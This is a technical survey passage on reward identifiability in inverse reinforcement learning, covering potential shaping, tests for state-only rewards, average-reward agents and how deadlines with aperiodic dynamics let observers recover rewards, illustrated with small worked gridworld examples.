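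Strictly optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, all the rewards that fit its behaviour have the same optimal policies, but they may rank the other policies differently. For example, an agent with three actions in a single state takes the first action whether the rewards are 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 0 and 2. A robot trained on the inferred reward but unable to take the first action would take the second under one of these rewards and the third under the other. If the agent breaks ties by always taking the same action, the observer cannot even recover the full set of optimal policies.

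Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is more demanding. In the three-state world, strictly optimal agents with rewards of 3, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, or of 0, 5 and 1, both go from A to B, so no amount of data from that environment could tell them apart. Now suppose that C leads back to A instead of to B. Both loops then take two steps, so each agent only has to compare r(B) with r(C). The first agent switches to C, and the second keeps going to B.

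Skalse and Abate proved that a reward that fits the behaviour in one environment comes with no guarantee after any change in the dynamics, however small. Their result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the next state as well. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A hidden reward of 1,000 for arriving at X and −1,000 for arriving at Y averages to zero, so it has no effect on behaviour. If the probabilities shift to 51% for X and 49% for Y, the same reward averages 20, which may outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

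Observers who have good reason to exclude such rewards still face a smaller problem. For state-action rewards, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the observer has to recover the reward up to a constant to carry behaviour over to new environments, and that knowing it up to potential shaping is not enough.

A particular prediction may require much less than knowing the reward up to a constant. If a toll makes C less attractive, a strictly optimal agent that already avoids C will keep avoiding it, and every reward in the feasible region implies this. Requiring the reward up to a constant makes sense when the observer doesn't yet know which changes to expect.

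An arbitrary reward that fits the behaviour is least adequate for interpreting the agent's motives. Kim and colleagues go too far, though, when they argue that the observer gains no meaningful understanding of the agent if very different rewards explain the behaviour equally well. In the three-state world, C is not the favourite state under any non-constant reward that fits, so the observer can assert this without knowing the rest of the reward. The observer has no such basis for saying whether the agent prefers A or B.

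Even a reward that is unique within the model can mislead if the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate found that mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This is especially concerning when the subjects are people, since much behavioural research suggests that they do not discount the future at a constant rate.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

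Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead ask the observer to specify how the reward will be used, assign a loss to each possible mistake, and choose the answer whose worst loss over all the fitting rewards is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

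The half-cube from the three-state world shows that an observation can narrow the range of one reward difference without narrowing that of another. With rewards between 0 and 1, r(C) − r(A) can be anything from −1 to 0.53. The most robust estimate is the midpoint, about −0.24, which is off by at most 0.76. Without the observation, the range would be −1 to 1 and the error could reach 1. For r(A) − r(B), the range is still −1 to 1 after the observation, so the most robust estimate is 0 and the error can still reach 1.

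Lazzati and Metelli give a larger example, in which a simulated person, Alice, prefers some objects on a three-lane road to others. They estimate how much higher her expected return is if she always steers right than if she always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. Across the rewards that fit six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary fitting reward could be off by 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers, and reporting only the estimate of 0.2 would conceal this.

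If the answer must be a reward, the most robust choice may not fit the behaviour at all. Similarly, if an unknown number is either 0 or 10, guessing 5 limits the error to 5, although 5 is certainly wrong. A reward that does not fit the behaviour can still be a sensible basis for a decision, but it does not describe what the agent wants.

Worst-case reasoning also brings back the problem of scale. If a reward fits the behaviour of a strictly optimal agent, so does that reward multiplied by any positive number, so the worst-case loss may be infinite unless the reward's size is limited. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. They also think the worst-case approach may be too cautious, and propose averaging over the fitting rewards instead. Because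 expected return is linear in the reward, the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the average reward.

The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 generally makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by choosing weights that make all policies equally likely, but that is also an assumption, and sometimes an odd one. In the two-state world, for example, an agent with a state-only reward would move back and forth forever only if it were indifferent. An observer with no basis for choosing weights can still report the full range of answers given by the rewards that fit the behaviour.

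## What one environment leaves undetermined

Even if an observer knows exactly how a soft-optimal agent behaves in one environment, several rewards are consistent with that behaviour. If the reward may depend on both the state and the action, one number per state remains undetermined, whether or not the environment is communicating. If the reward may depend only on the state, the observer can sometimes recover it up to a constant. This depends on which states the agent can choose between in a single step, not on whether it can eventually reach every state. Whether the environment is communicating matters more for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

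### All the rewards that fit a policy

A soft-optimal agent takes action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s),

where E[V(s')] is the expected value of the next state after action a in state s. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and λ needs only V to compute the reward from the last equation. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy does not constrain V. If we replace V in that equation with any function v that assigns a number to each state, a soft-optimal agent with the resulting reward follows the observed policy and has v as its value function.

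To prove this, let V be the agent's true value function under the constructed reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the formula for V gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s')]), summed over actions a.

The right-hand side is a weighted average. In the state where g is lowest, every exponent on the right is at least γ times that lowest value, so the lowest value is at least γ times itself and, since γ is below 1, cannot be negative. By the same reasoning, the highest value of g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent's choice probabilities are the observed ones.

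Suppose that the agent in the three-state world goes from A to B 73% of the time and from A to C 27% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Three choices of v give these rewards:

| v(A), v(B), v(C) | A to B | A to C | B to A | C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 9.69 | 8.69 | −9 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 0 | −9.31 | −1.31 | 10 | −9 |

All three rewards produce the same 73 to 27 split. In the last row, the reward for going to B is 8 lower than for going to C, but the agent still prefers B because it receives a reward of 10 on leaving B. In the first row, the whole preference comes from immediate reward, as if the agent did not look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods based on maximum entropy tacitly make this assumption.

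Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n remain free. The three-state world has four rewards and one independent percentage, which leaves three rewards free.

The proof uses the discount factor and the positive choice probabilities, but not the routes between states, so the observer faces as many unknowns in a communicating grid as in one of the same size with a one-way door. As with strictly optimal agents, letting the reward depend on the action makes the model impossible to refute, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability fits some reward.

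### Potential shaping

Suppose that two rewards fit the same policy and have value functions v₁ and v₂. If φ = v₂ − v₁, the second reward minus the first is

φ(s) − γ E[φ(s')].

Adding a term of this form to a reward is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. They showed that it preserves the optimal policies of a strictly optimal agent. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the reason. On each step the agent gains φ for the state it is in and loses γφ for the state it enters. This loss cancels the discounted gain on the next step, so over an infinite future only φ of the starting state remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy gains the same amount. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case in which φ equals c/(1 − γ) in every state.

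For a soft-optimal agent, shaping is the only ambiguity in a state-action reward, because every reward that fits the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula with its own value function. Kang traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended it to infinite sets of states and actions for agents with a fixed horizon.

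A strictly optimal agent leaves more undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every reward that fits an agent who sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. The observer may again choose any v. Each action the agent takes must have a reward of v(s) − γE[v(s')], and each action it avoids may have any reward below the value of that expression for that action.

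These results assume that the observer sees the agent's policy. Skalse and colleagues found that an observer who sees only trajectories also can't determine the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach from its starting states. A communicating environment has no such transitions, so trajectories eventually give the same information about a soft-optimal agent as its policy does.

Ng, Harada and Russell allowed the reward to depend on the next state, which makes the ambiguity harder to remove. The reward can then include γφ(s') for the state the agent actually enters, and the terms cancel under any dynamics. A reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the expected value of γφ(s'), which depends on the environment's transition probabilities. A second environment can help because the same terms may not cancel under different transition probabilities.

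Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. Kang calls this the anchor action. In Rust's study of bus engines, it is replacing the engine, whose cost the model specifies in advance. Suppose an observer of the three-state world knows that the moves from A to C, C to B and B to A all pay nothing. Then V(B) = 0.9 V(A) and V(C) = 0.81 V(A), and the formula for the move from A to C becomes

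0 = −1.31 + V(A) − 0.9 × 0.81 V(A).

This gives V(A) = 4.85, and the formula for the move from A to B then gives a reward of 0.61. The method works in any environment, communicating or not.

Kang describes setting the anchor rewards to zero as a normalisation that does not restrict the agent's possible preferences. This is true within one environment, because shaping can always bring the anchor rewards to zero. But if the true anchor rewards are not zero, the observer recovers a shaped version of the agent's reward and may predict its behaviour wrongly when the dynamics change. The assumption is safest when the observer has independent evidence for it, as with the price of an engine.

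### A test for state-only rewards

If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, they can rule out most shaping terms. The term φ(s) − γE[φ(s')] must be the same for every action available in s, so the expected value of φ at the next state cannot depend on the action.

Let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere, and let a₀ be any reference action. The condition on φ is

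(T(a) − T(a₀))φ = 0 for every action a.

Constant vectors always satisfy it, because each row of T(a) and of T(a₀) sums to 1. Cao and colleagues proved that, if some state-only reward fits the behaviour, the behaviour identifies that reward up to a constant if and only if only constant vectors satisfy it.

A non-constant φ cannot change the reward by the same amount in every state. In the state where φ is highest, the change is at least (1 − γ) times that highest value, and in the state where φ is lowest, it is at most (1 − γ) times that lowest value, so the two changes differ.

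The test uses a matrix built from differences in next-state probabilities. One action in each state serves as the reference, and every other action there contributes a row equal to its next-state probabilities minus those of the reference action. The environment passes if the matrix's rank is one less than the number of states. An environment with 100 states therefore needs at least 99 non-reference actions in total. The three-state world fails because it needs two and has only one.

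This test uses only the dynamics, so an observer can run it before collecting any behaviour. The policy is needed to check whether any state-only reward fits. According to Cao and colleagues, one does if and only if some v satisfies

λ(log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀])

for every state and action.

In the earlier world, where an agent in X or Y can stay or go to the other state, a state-only reward requires the log odds of leaving X to equal γ(v(Y) − v(X))/λ and the log odds of leaving Y to be the negative of that. So if the agent leaves X 73% of the time, it must leave Y 27% of the time. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this behaviour implies that Y's reward is 1.11 higher than X's. If the agent instead leaves both states 73% of the time, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest that an observer could then solve the equations by least squares, which gives a reward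 that depends on the action as little as possible in the least-squares sense.

An environment can pass the test but still be difficult in practice. Suppose one action in X leads to Y with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.50, and both otherwise leave the agent in X. The log odds between the two actions are then only 0.009 times the difference in value between Y and X, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated log odds shifts the inferred difference by 1.1.

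### Linked states

If all moves are deterministic, an observer can run the test on a graph. Each row of T(a) − T(a₀) has 1 for the state that a leads to and −1 for the state that a₀ leads to, or is zero if both lead to the same state. The condition therefore requires φ to be equal at any two states that the agent can reach in one step from a common state.

Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, possibly by different actions. They are linked if a chain of direct links joins them. φ must have the same value at all linked states, so it is constant if every state is linked to every other. If the states form several linked groups, φ can take a different value in each group, and the state-only rewards that fit the behaviour have as many free dimensions as there are groups, one of which is always the addition of a constant to the reward.

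A state that the agent can never enter forms a group of its own. If the agent starts in such a state, it collects that state's reward exactly once whatever it does, so the size of that reward cannot be inferred from its choices.

Cao and colleagues also describe states as failing to be linked if there are two sets, S₀ and S₁, such that the agent is in S₀ exactly when its next state will be in S₁, and S₁ does not contain every state. A reward for being in S₁ could then be replaced by a reward for being in S₀ one step earlier, reduced by the factor γ. The agent gets the same benefit either way, apart from a constant that depends on where it starts.

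With random transitions, linking alone is not enough. Suppose one action leads to Y for certain and the only other leads to X or Z with equal probability. X, Y and Z are all linked. But if φ is 0 in X, 1 in Y and 2 in Z, its expected value is 1 under both actions, so the agent's choice here cannot rule out this φ.

Cao and colleagues therefore require the number of linearly independent next-state distributions at each state to equal the number of possible next states. This example has three next states but only two distributions, so the agent would need a third action, such as one that always leads to X. A grid in which one move in ten slips in a random direction meets the requirement, because each action still favours a different cell, except for actions that run into the same corner. If an environment meets this requirement or has deterministic moves, it passes the exact test if and only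 if all its states are linked.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) introduced the linking condition and called environments that satisfy it decomposable. Cao and colleagues found that the original statement was unclear about the role of actions and, on some readings, was not sufficient. For example, if each state has only one action and that action can lead to any state, all states are linked. But the agent never makes a choice, so an observer cannot learn anything about its reward from its behaviour.

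Fu and colleagues wanted the condition for adversarial IRL, a method that trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from an imitator's. The classifier's score for a transition has the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h the shaping term. Kang shows that if λ = 1, moves are deterministic and training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a|s). An observer could get this number directly from choice frequencies, so the adversarial training adds no information. Separating g from h still requires a state-only reward and linked states.

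### Communicating and linking compared

Communicating concerns where the agent can get to over any number of steps, whereas linking concerns where it can choose to go next. An environment can have either property without the other. All moves in these examples are deterministic:

| Environment | Communicating | All states linked |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state world | yes | no |
| Three-state world in which the agent can also stay in B | yes | yes |
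| Four-by-four grid whose opposite edges join | yes | no |
| Four-by-four grid with outer walls and a one-way door | no | yes |
| One state with moves to itself and to two absorbing states | no | yes |

In the three-state world, the agent's only choice is between B and C, so those two states are linked and A is on its own. Taking φ = 1 in A and 0 elsewhere gives a change of +1 in A, −γ in B and 0 in C. Both routes from A confirm that this change does not affect the agent's choice. The short loop adds 1 at A and then −γ at B one step later, which is worth −γ² at the start, so it adds 1 − γ² before the agent returns to A. The long loop adds 1 at A, nothing at C, and −γ at B two steps later, so it adds 1 − γ³. On its return the agent faces the same prospects again, discounted by γ² or γ³. If these prospects add 1 to its return, the totals are

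1 − γ² + γ² = 1 and 1 − γ³ + γ³ = 1,

so the change adds 1 to the value of A by either route.

If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, subtracting three times this change gives rewards of 0, 2.7 and 1. An agent with the first set is rewarded most for A and an agent with the second is rewarded most for B, but both go from A to B with the same probability.

If the agent can also stay in B, it has a choice there between A and B, which links A to the other two states. The change above would then affect behaviour, because an agent that stayed in B would receive the −γ without the +1 that follows at A. If the agent goes from A to B 73% of the time and stays in B half the time, with λ = 1, these percentages determine both reward differences. A's reward is 0.80 higher than C's, and B's is 0.42 higher than C's.

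It matters where the observer adds the option. Letting the agent stay in C would not separate A from B, because it would give the agent a choice between B and C, which are already linked. The observer would measure the same difference in value a second time, which is useful for checking the model.

More actions do not necessarily help either. Suppose the four-by-four grid has no walls, so an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. The agent has four actions in each cell, so its policy provides 48 independent percentages for only 16 unknown rewards. But if we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move takes the agent from one colour to the other. Adding 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting γ from that of every white cell therefore does not change the policy. If the grid has outer walls, an agent that walks into one stays on the same colour, which removes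 this ambiguity.

The grid with a one-way door is not communicating, but it passes the test. The cells within each half are all linked because an agent next to a wall can either stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. The door links the halves because the agent there can either go through or stay on the left. An observer who knows what the agent would do in every cell can recover its state-only reward up to a constant, even though the agent can never return to the left half once it leaves.

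The last environment in the table is the simplest example of this kind. From a state s, the agent can stay or move to one of two absorbing states, G₁ and G₂, so all three states are linked. Suppose it stays 50% of the time, moves to G₁ 30% and moves to G₂ 20%, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The log odds of G₁ over G₂ are 0.41, so G₁'s value is 0.41/0.9, or 0.45, higher than G₂'s. An absorbing state's value is ten times its reward, because the agent collects that reward on every later step. G₁'s reward is therefore 0.045 higher than G₂'s.

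The same calculation puts the reward of s 0.59 below that of G₂, although staying in s is the agent's most frequent choice. The agent gets an entropy bonus only while it still has a choice, so with equal rewards in all three states it would stay about 80% of the time. It stays only half the time, which implies that s has a lower reward than the alternatives. An observer who sees only trajectories would need many runs to estimate the agent's action probabilities, because each run soon ends in an absorbing state.

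### Agents that maximise a long-run average

So far, the agent has discounted future rewards, so a reward it collects only once still affects its return. Such a reward does not affect the average reward per step over an unlimited future. If the agent maximises this average, then having a communicating decision process does limit what remains ambiguous about the reward.

Let x(s,a) be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, set out the constraints on these fractions. They cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

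Σ x(s,a), summed over a, equals Σ x(s',a') T(s|s',a'), summed over s' and a', for every state s.

The long-run average reward is the sum of r(s,a)x(s,a), so maximising it under these constraints is a linear program. Not every solution of the constraints corresponds to a policy. In the world where an agent can stay or go in X and Y, the constraints allow it to spend half its time staying in X and half staying in Y. No fixed policy does this, because the agent would have to spend some of its time moving between X and Y. A policy can come as close as we like by moving rarely enough. Yu and colleagues prove that, in weakly communicating environments, only solutions on the boundary of the set can lack a corresponding policy.

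Now suppose that adding d(s,a) to the reward changes every policy's long-run average by the same amount, c. If the environment is communicating, then d must be a constant plus undiscounted shaping. The following argument is a derivation from the constraints of the linear program, not a theorem quoted from a paper:

1. Take a policy that gives every action positive probability. In a communicating environment its chain is irreducible, so every x(s,a) is positive.
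2. Change the fractions slightly in any direction z that keeps their total at 1 and keeps entries and exits balanced. If the change is small enough, all the fractions stay positive. A policy that chooses actions in each state in proportion to the new fractions achieves them.
3. Adding d also changes this new policy's average by c, so the sum of d(s,a)z(s,a) is zero. This holds for every permitted direction z.
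4. By linear algebra, d must then be a combination of the coefficients in the equality constraints. The constraint on the total contributes a constant, and the balance constraint for each state contributes a multiple h(s).

The result is

d(s,a) = c + h(s) − E[h(s')].

The converse is easier to show. Along a trajectory, the h terms cancel except at the two ends, and what remains, divided by the number of steps, goes to zero in the long run. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) similarly observes that undiscounted shaping leaves the expected total reward around a loop unchanged.

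To apply this to observed behaviour, consider an agent that maximises the long-run average of its reward plus the entropy bonus. In a communicating environment, the best achievable average ρ is the same from every state, and the agent's policy satisfies

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + ρ + h(s) − E[h(s')].

This is the earlier formula without discounting and with ρ added. Any choice of ρ and h fits the behaviour. Under such a reward, any policy's average reward, including the bonus, is ρ minus λ times the average divergence of its choice probabilities from π. The divergence is never negative, and in a communicating environment its average is zero only if the policy is π. All rewards that fit the behaviour therefore differ by a constant plus undiscounted shaping, and they rank policies in that environment in the same order by long-run average.

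This can fail if the environment is not communicating. For example, the world with X and Y could have an added entrance state E, where one action leads to X and the other to Y. The agent leaves E for good on its first step, so the environment is only weakly communicating. Adding 1,000 to the reward for going from E to X changes no policy's long-run average. But this change is not a constant plus shaping, because the bonus would require h(X) and h(Y) to differ by 1,000, while the unchanged rewards in X and Y require them to be equal. The agent has no reason to prefer either action in E, so its choice there gives no information about their rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same bonus would probably determine its choice.

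If E had only one action, h(E) could absorb any change to its reward, and the ambiguity would be no larger than in a communicating environment. The communicating property is therefore sufficient for this result, but not necessary.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, Wu, Ke and Wu (2023) developed algorithms for inferring rewards from agents of this kind, partly because earlier methods required the observer to know the discount factor. Wu, Ke and Wu assume that every policy produces an ergodic chain, which is a much stronger condition than communicating. Even the three-state world does not satisfy it. The derivation above needs only one policy that keeps visiting every state.

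For agents with a fixed horizon, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a close analogue that does not require the environment to be communicating. They show that a change to the reward is potential shaping exactly when, with that change alone as the reward, every action is as good as the policy's average, for every policy. This condition applies to every state at every time step, so it also covers rewards in states that the agent visits only once, which would not affect a long-run average.

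Even when the long-run argument applies, the remaining shaping can hide what the agent values. In the three-state world, adding 1 to A's reward and subtracting 1 from B's leaves the average around both loops unchanged, because each loop passes through A once and B once. An observer could therefore watch an average-maximising agent there forever without learning how the reward is divided between A and B, unless a deadline cuts some loops short.

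## Using a deadline: connectivity and cycle lengths

When an agent has a known deadline, its last decision depends only on the immediate reward, the decision before that also depends on the reward one step later, and so on. If the reward function stays the same, an observer can use changes in the agent's choices over time to separate immediate from later reward. Kim and colleagues studied soft-optimal agents in environments with deterministic moves. They proved that, in a communicating environment, a long enough run with a deadline determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that its cycle lengths have no common divisor above 1.

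### Choices near the deadline

Suppose the agent makes T decisions and then stops, with no reward afterwards. The number T is the horizon. Let V(s,k) be the agent's expected return from state s, including entropy bonuses, when it has k decisions left, so V(s,0) = 0. The choice probabilities now depend on k as well:

λ log π(a|s,k) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s',k−1)] − V(s,k).

With one decision left, the expected future value is zero, so λ times the log odds between two actions equals the difference in their immediate rewards. With two decisions left, any change in those log odds comes from the values of the next states.

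Consider two agents in the three-state world, with λ = 1 and no discounting. One has rewards of 3, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other has rewards of 0, 3 and 1. For both agents the short loop pays 3 and the long loop pays 4, so they behave identically when the deadline is far away. Near the deadline they do not. The table gives the probability that each agent goes from A to B:

| Decisions left | Rewards 3, 0, 1 | Rewards 0, 3, 1 |
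|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | 94% | 42% |
| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| Very many | 67% | 67% |

With one decision left, both agents are indifferent, because they have already received the reward for A and will receive nothing for the state they enter. With two left, the agent collects either r(B) or r(C) before it stops, so the log odds of going to B equal r(B) − r(C). This is −1 for the first agent and 2 for the second. With three left, going to B leads back to A, where the agent gets an entropy bonus of log 2, while going to C leads to B. The log odds are then r(A) − r(C) + log 2. The probabilities of going to B with two and three decisions left are therefore enough to recover all three rewards up to a constant.

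A strictly optimal agent would reveal less, but still more than it does without a deadline. With the first set of rewards, it would go to C with two decisions left and to B with three left, which shows that it ranks A above C and C above B.

Economists use the same idea. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), when utilities are constant over time, time shifts only the value of continuing, which can also help identify the discount factor. *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model* gives conditions under which an observer can recover the utilities of all actions when one of them ends the process, without fixing the utility of an anchor action in advance.

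### Reaching every state-action pair at the same time

Kim and colleagues represent an environment as a graph with a node for each state-action pair. An arrow leads from (s,a) to (s',a') if taking action a in s can lead to s'. The three-state world has four nodes, one for each possible move.

This graph is strongly connected if the environment is communicating. To get from (s,a) to (s',a'), the agent takes action a, follows a route from wherever it lands to s', and takes action a' there. The converse also holds, since a route between two pairs gives a route between their states. This graph has the same cycle lengths as the graph of states, so an observer can check for aperiodicity on the graph of states, which is smaller.

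A graph is coverable if, for some number of steps t, the agent can get from one of its initial pairs to any pair in exactly t steps. This is stricter than being able to reach every pair eventually. In the three-state world, an agent that starts by going from A to B can be at any of the four pairs five steps later, but at only some of them four steps later.

Kim and colleagues proved that a strongly connected graph is coverable if and only if it is aperiodic. For example, the agent in the three-state world can return to A in two or three steps. By combining these loops, it can return after any larger number of steps, so it can use up spare time before heading for its target. Conversely, if the agent can cover a graph in t steps, it can also cover it in t + 1. The initial pair therefore lies on cycles of lengths t and t + 1, which have no common divisor above 1, so the graph is aperiodic.

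Their main theorem assumes that behaviour determines the total rewards of trajectories up to a constant (weak identifiability). This holds for a soft-optimal agent in an environment with deterministic transitions and a single starting state. If the graph is also coverable in T₀ steps, behaviour over a horizon of at least 2T₀ steps determines the reward of every state-action pair up to one constant. If a strongly connected graph is not coverable, no horizon is long enough.

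The factor of two has a short explanation. If a change to the rewards leaves behaviour unaffected, it must add the same amount to the total reward of every trajectory from the start.

1. Compare two trajectories that differ only in their last pair. The change must be the same for both last pairs.
2. Now compare two trajectories that split one step earlier. By step 1, the change is the same for the two pairs just after the split, so it must also be the same for the two last pairs.
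3. Continuing in this way, the change must be the same for any two pairs that the agent can reach in exactly k steps from a common pair.
4. With k = T₀, the covering pair leads to every pair in the graph, so the change is constant.

The first T₀ steps let the agent be at any pair when the trajectories split, and the last T₀ steps make all pairs comparable.

### Periodic environments and the option to stay

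Four rooms in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, form a communicating environment in which a deadline doesn't help enough. The agent must move to a neighbouring room at every step, so it alternates between odd and even rooms, and every cycle has even length.

In such an environment, Cao and colleagues add c to the reward of one group of states and subtract c/γ from the other. With γ = 0.9 and c = 9, the odd rooms gain 9 and the even rooms lose 10. An agent that starts in room 1 gains 9 on its first step and loses 10 on its second, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. These cancel, as do the changes on every later pair of steps. If the number of steps is odd, the last gain is left over, but it is the same on every route. The agent therefore has no reason to behave differently at any horizon, and the observer cannot detect the change with any amount of data.

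Adding the option to stay in just one room fixes this, because staying creates a cycle of length 1 and the cycle lengths then have no common divisor above 1. An agent that stays in room 1 now collects the extra 9 twice in a row, and the change affects its choices. Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 decisions are enough if the agent starts in a room where it can stay and every other state is at most d moves away. For the ring, d + 1 is three.

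For aperiodicity, it does not matter which state offers the option, unlike in the infinite-horizon problem with state-only rewards.

Kim and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who wants to infer what male mice value in a maze containing cheese, the scent of females, and traps. They advise designing the maze so that a mouse can stay where it is. A real mouse can nearly always stand still, so the advice is at least as important for recording the data as for building the maze. In a maze without loops, moves between neighbouring junctions always alternate between two groups of junctions. A researcher who records only these moves, and not waiting, therefore represents an aperiodic environment as a periodic one.

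Many standard models include a way to stay in the same state. In the gridworld in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that tries to leave the grid remains in its cell. The mazes in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have an explicit waiting action.

### Two algorithms

Kim and colleagues' first algorithm is for strongly connected graphs. It builds the graph of state-action pairs and uses a 1977 method by Eric Denardo to find the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths. If this divisor is 1, the environment passes the test. The algorithm takes time and memory proportional to the number of arrows in the graph.

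A standard way to compute this divisor is to pick a starting node and label every node with its distance from there. For each arrow from u to v, the observer calculates

label(u) + 1 − label(v),

and takes the greatest common divisor of the results. In the three-state world, starting from A, the labels are 0 for A and 1 for both B and C. The arrow from B to A gives 2, the arrow from C to B gives 1, and the other two give 0. The divisor is 1, so the world is aperiodic.

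The second algorithm works on any graph. For n state-action pairs, it forms the n-by-n matrix of transition probabilities between pairs when actions are chosen at random, then raises this matrix to the power n². The graph is coverable if the rows for the initial pairs in the resulting matrix contain no zeros. For 400 pairs, the power is 160,000, which takes about 18 steps by repeated squaring. The running time is of order n³ log n and the memory of order n².

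An environment that isn't communicating can still pass the second test. In the four-by-four grid with a one-way door, suppose the door is in the top row and the agent starts in the top-left corner. The agent can use up time by walking into the wall and then go to any cell. The farthest cell is six moves away, so by the d + 1 rule, seven decisions are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. If the agent starts on the right of the door, it never reaches the left half, so its behaviour contains no information about the rewards there.

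### Seven decisions in the three-state world

Cao and colleagues use the three-state world as an example, with no discounting and a start in A. Its two loops take two and three steps, and the other states are one move from A, so their general formula gives a sufficient horizon of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Over seven decisions, the agent can visit the states in seven different orders, but these produce only three sets of visit counts:

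| Example of a route | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The rows are linearly independent, since their determinant is −7. Subtracting the second row from the third leaves one visit to A minus one visit to C, so if the reward depends only on the state and λ = 1, the log odds between those two routes equal r(A) − r(C). Subtracting the first row from the second gives r(B) − r(C) in the same way. To compare routes fairly, the observer has to count the final move as part of the route, because an agent that ends in A still chooses between B and C.

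For the agent with rewards of 3, 0 and 1, the three routes have total rewards of 11, 10 and 12. The agent therefore takes the third route e², or about 7.4, times as often as the second, and the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. These ratios give the correct reward differences, 2 and −1.

The agent does not need seven decisions, because five are enough. The theorem of Kim and colleagues guarantees success only for 11 or more. Without discounting, four are too few, because every route of four states starting from A visits A exactly twice. Raising A's reward by 1 and lowering those of B and C by 1 would therefore leave every route's total unchanged.

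The same world fails the infinite-horizon test for state-only rewards, because A is not linked to B or C. The two results are consistent because the two problems involve different behaviour. Without a deadline, lowering B's reward by γ and raising A's by 1 does not change the agent's behaviour, because it always visits A right after B. With a deadline, an agent that makes its last decision in B receives B's lower reward but never A's higher one, so it becomes less willing to end in B.

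In the step-by-step argument above, linking compares states that the agent can reach in one step from a common state. A deadline also lets us compare states that take two or more steps to reach from a common state, as long as the number of steps is the same for each. For example, after two moves from A the agent can be in either A or B, so a deadline allows the comparison between A and B that the infinite-horizon test lacks.

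### Random moves

When moves are random, an aperiodic communicating environment may not be enough to recover the reward. The earlier counterexample by Kim and colleagues, which has uniformly random transitions, shows this. Cao and colleagues give two conditions that cover such cases, and also allow a known terminal reward, which the agent receives for the state where it finishes.

The first condition is full access, which an environment has at horizon T if an agent that acts at random could be in any state when it makes its last decision. Cao and colleagues proved that recovering the reward up to a constant from a fixed starting state requires full access at some horizon.

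The second is full action rank. Each sequence of actions produces a row of expected discounted visits, with one entry per state. An environment with N states has full action rank if N of these rows are linearly independent. In an environment with full access, the time-dependent policy determines the reward up to a constant if the environment also has full action rank, but otherwise the reward remains ambiguous.

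The proof reduces the problem to N unknown numbers. If the terminal reward is zero, the policy at the last decision gives

r(s,a) = V(s,1) + λ log π(a|s,1),

so the observer needs only V(s,1) for each state. Each sequence of actions from the start then provides one linear equation, whose coefficients are the expected visits. In the uniform-random environment, all sequences have the same expected visits, so the rank is 1 and the observer has a single equation however long the agent acts.

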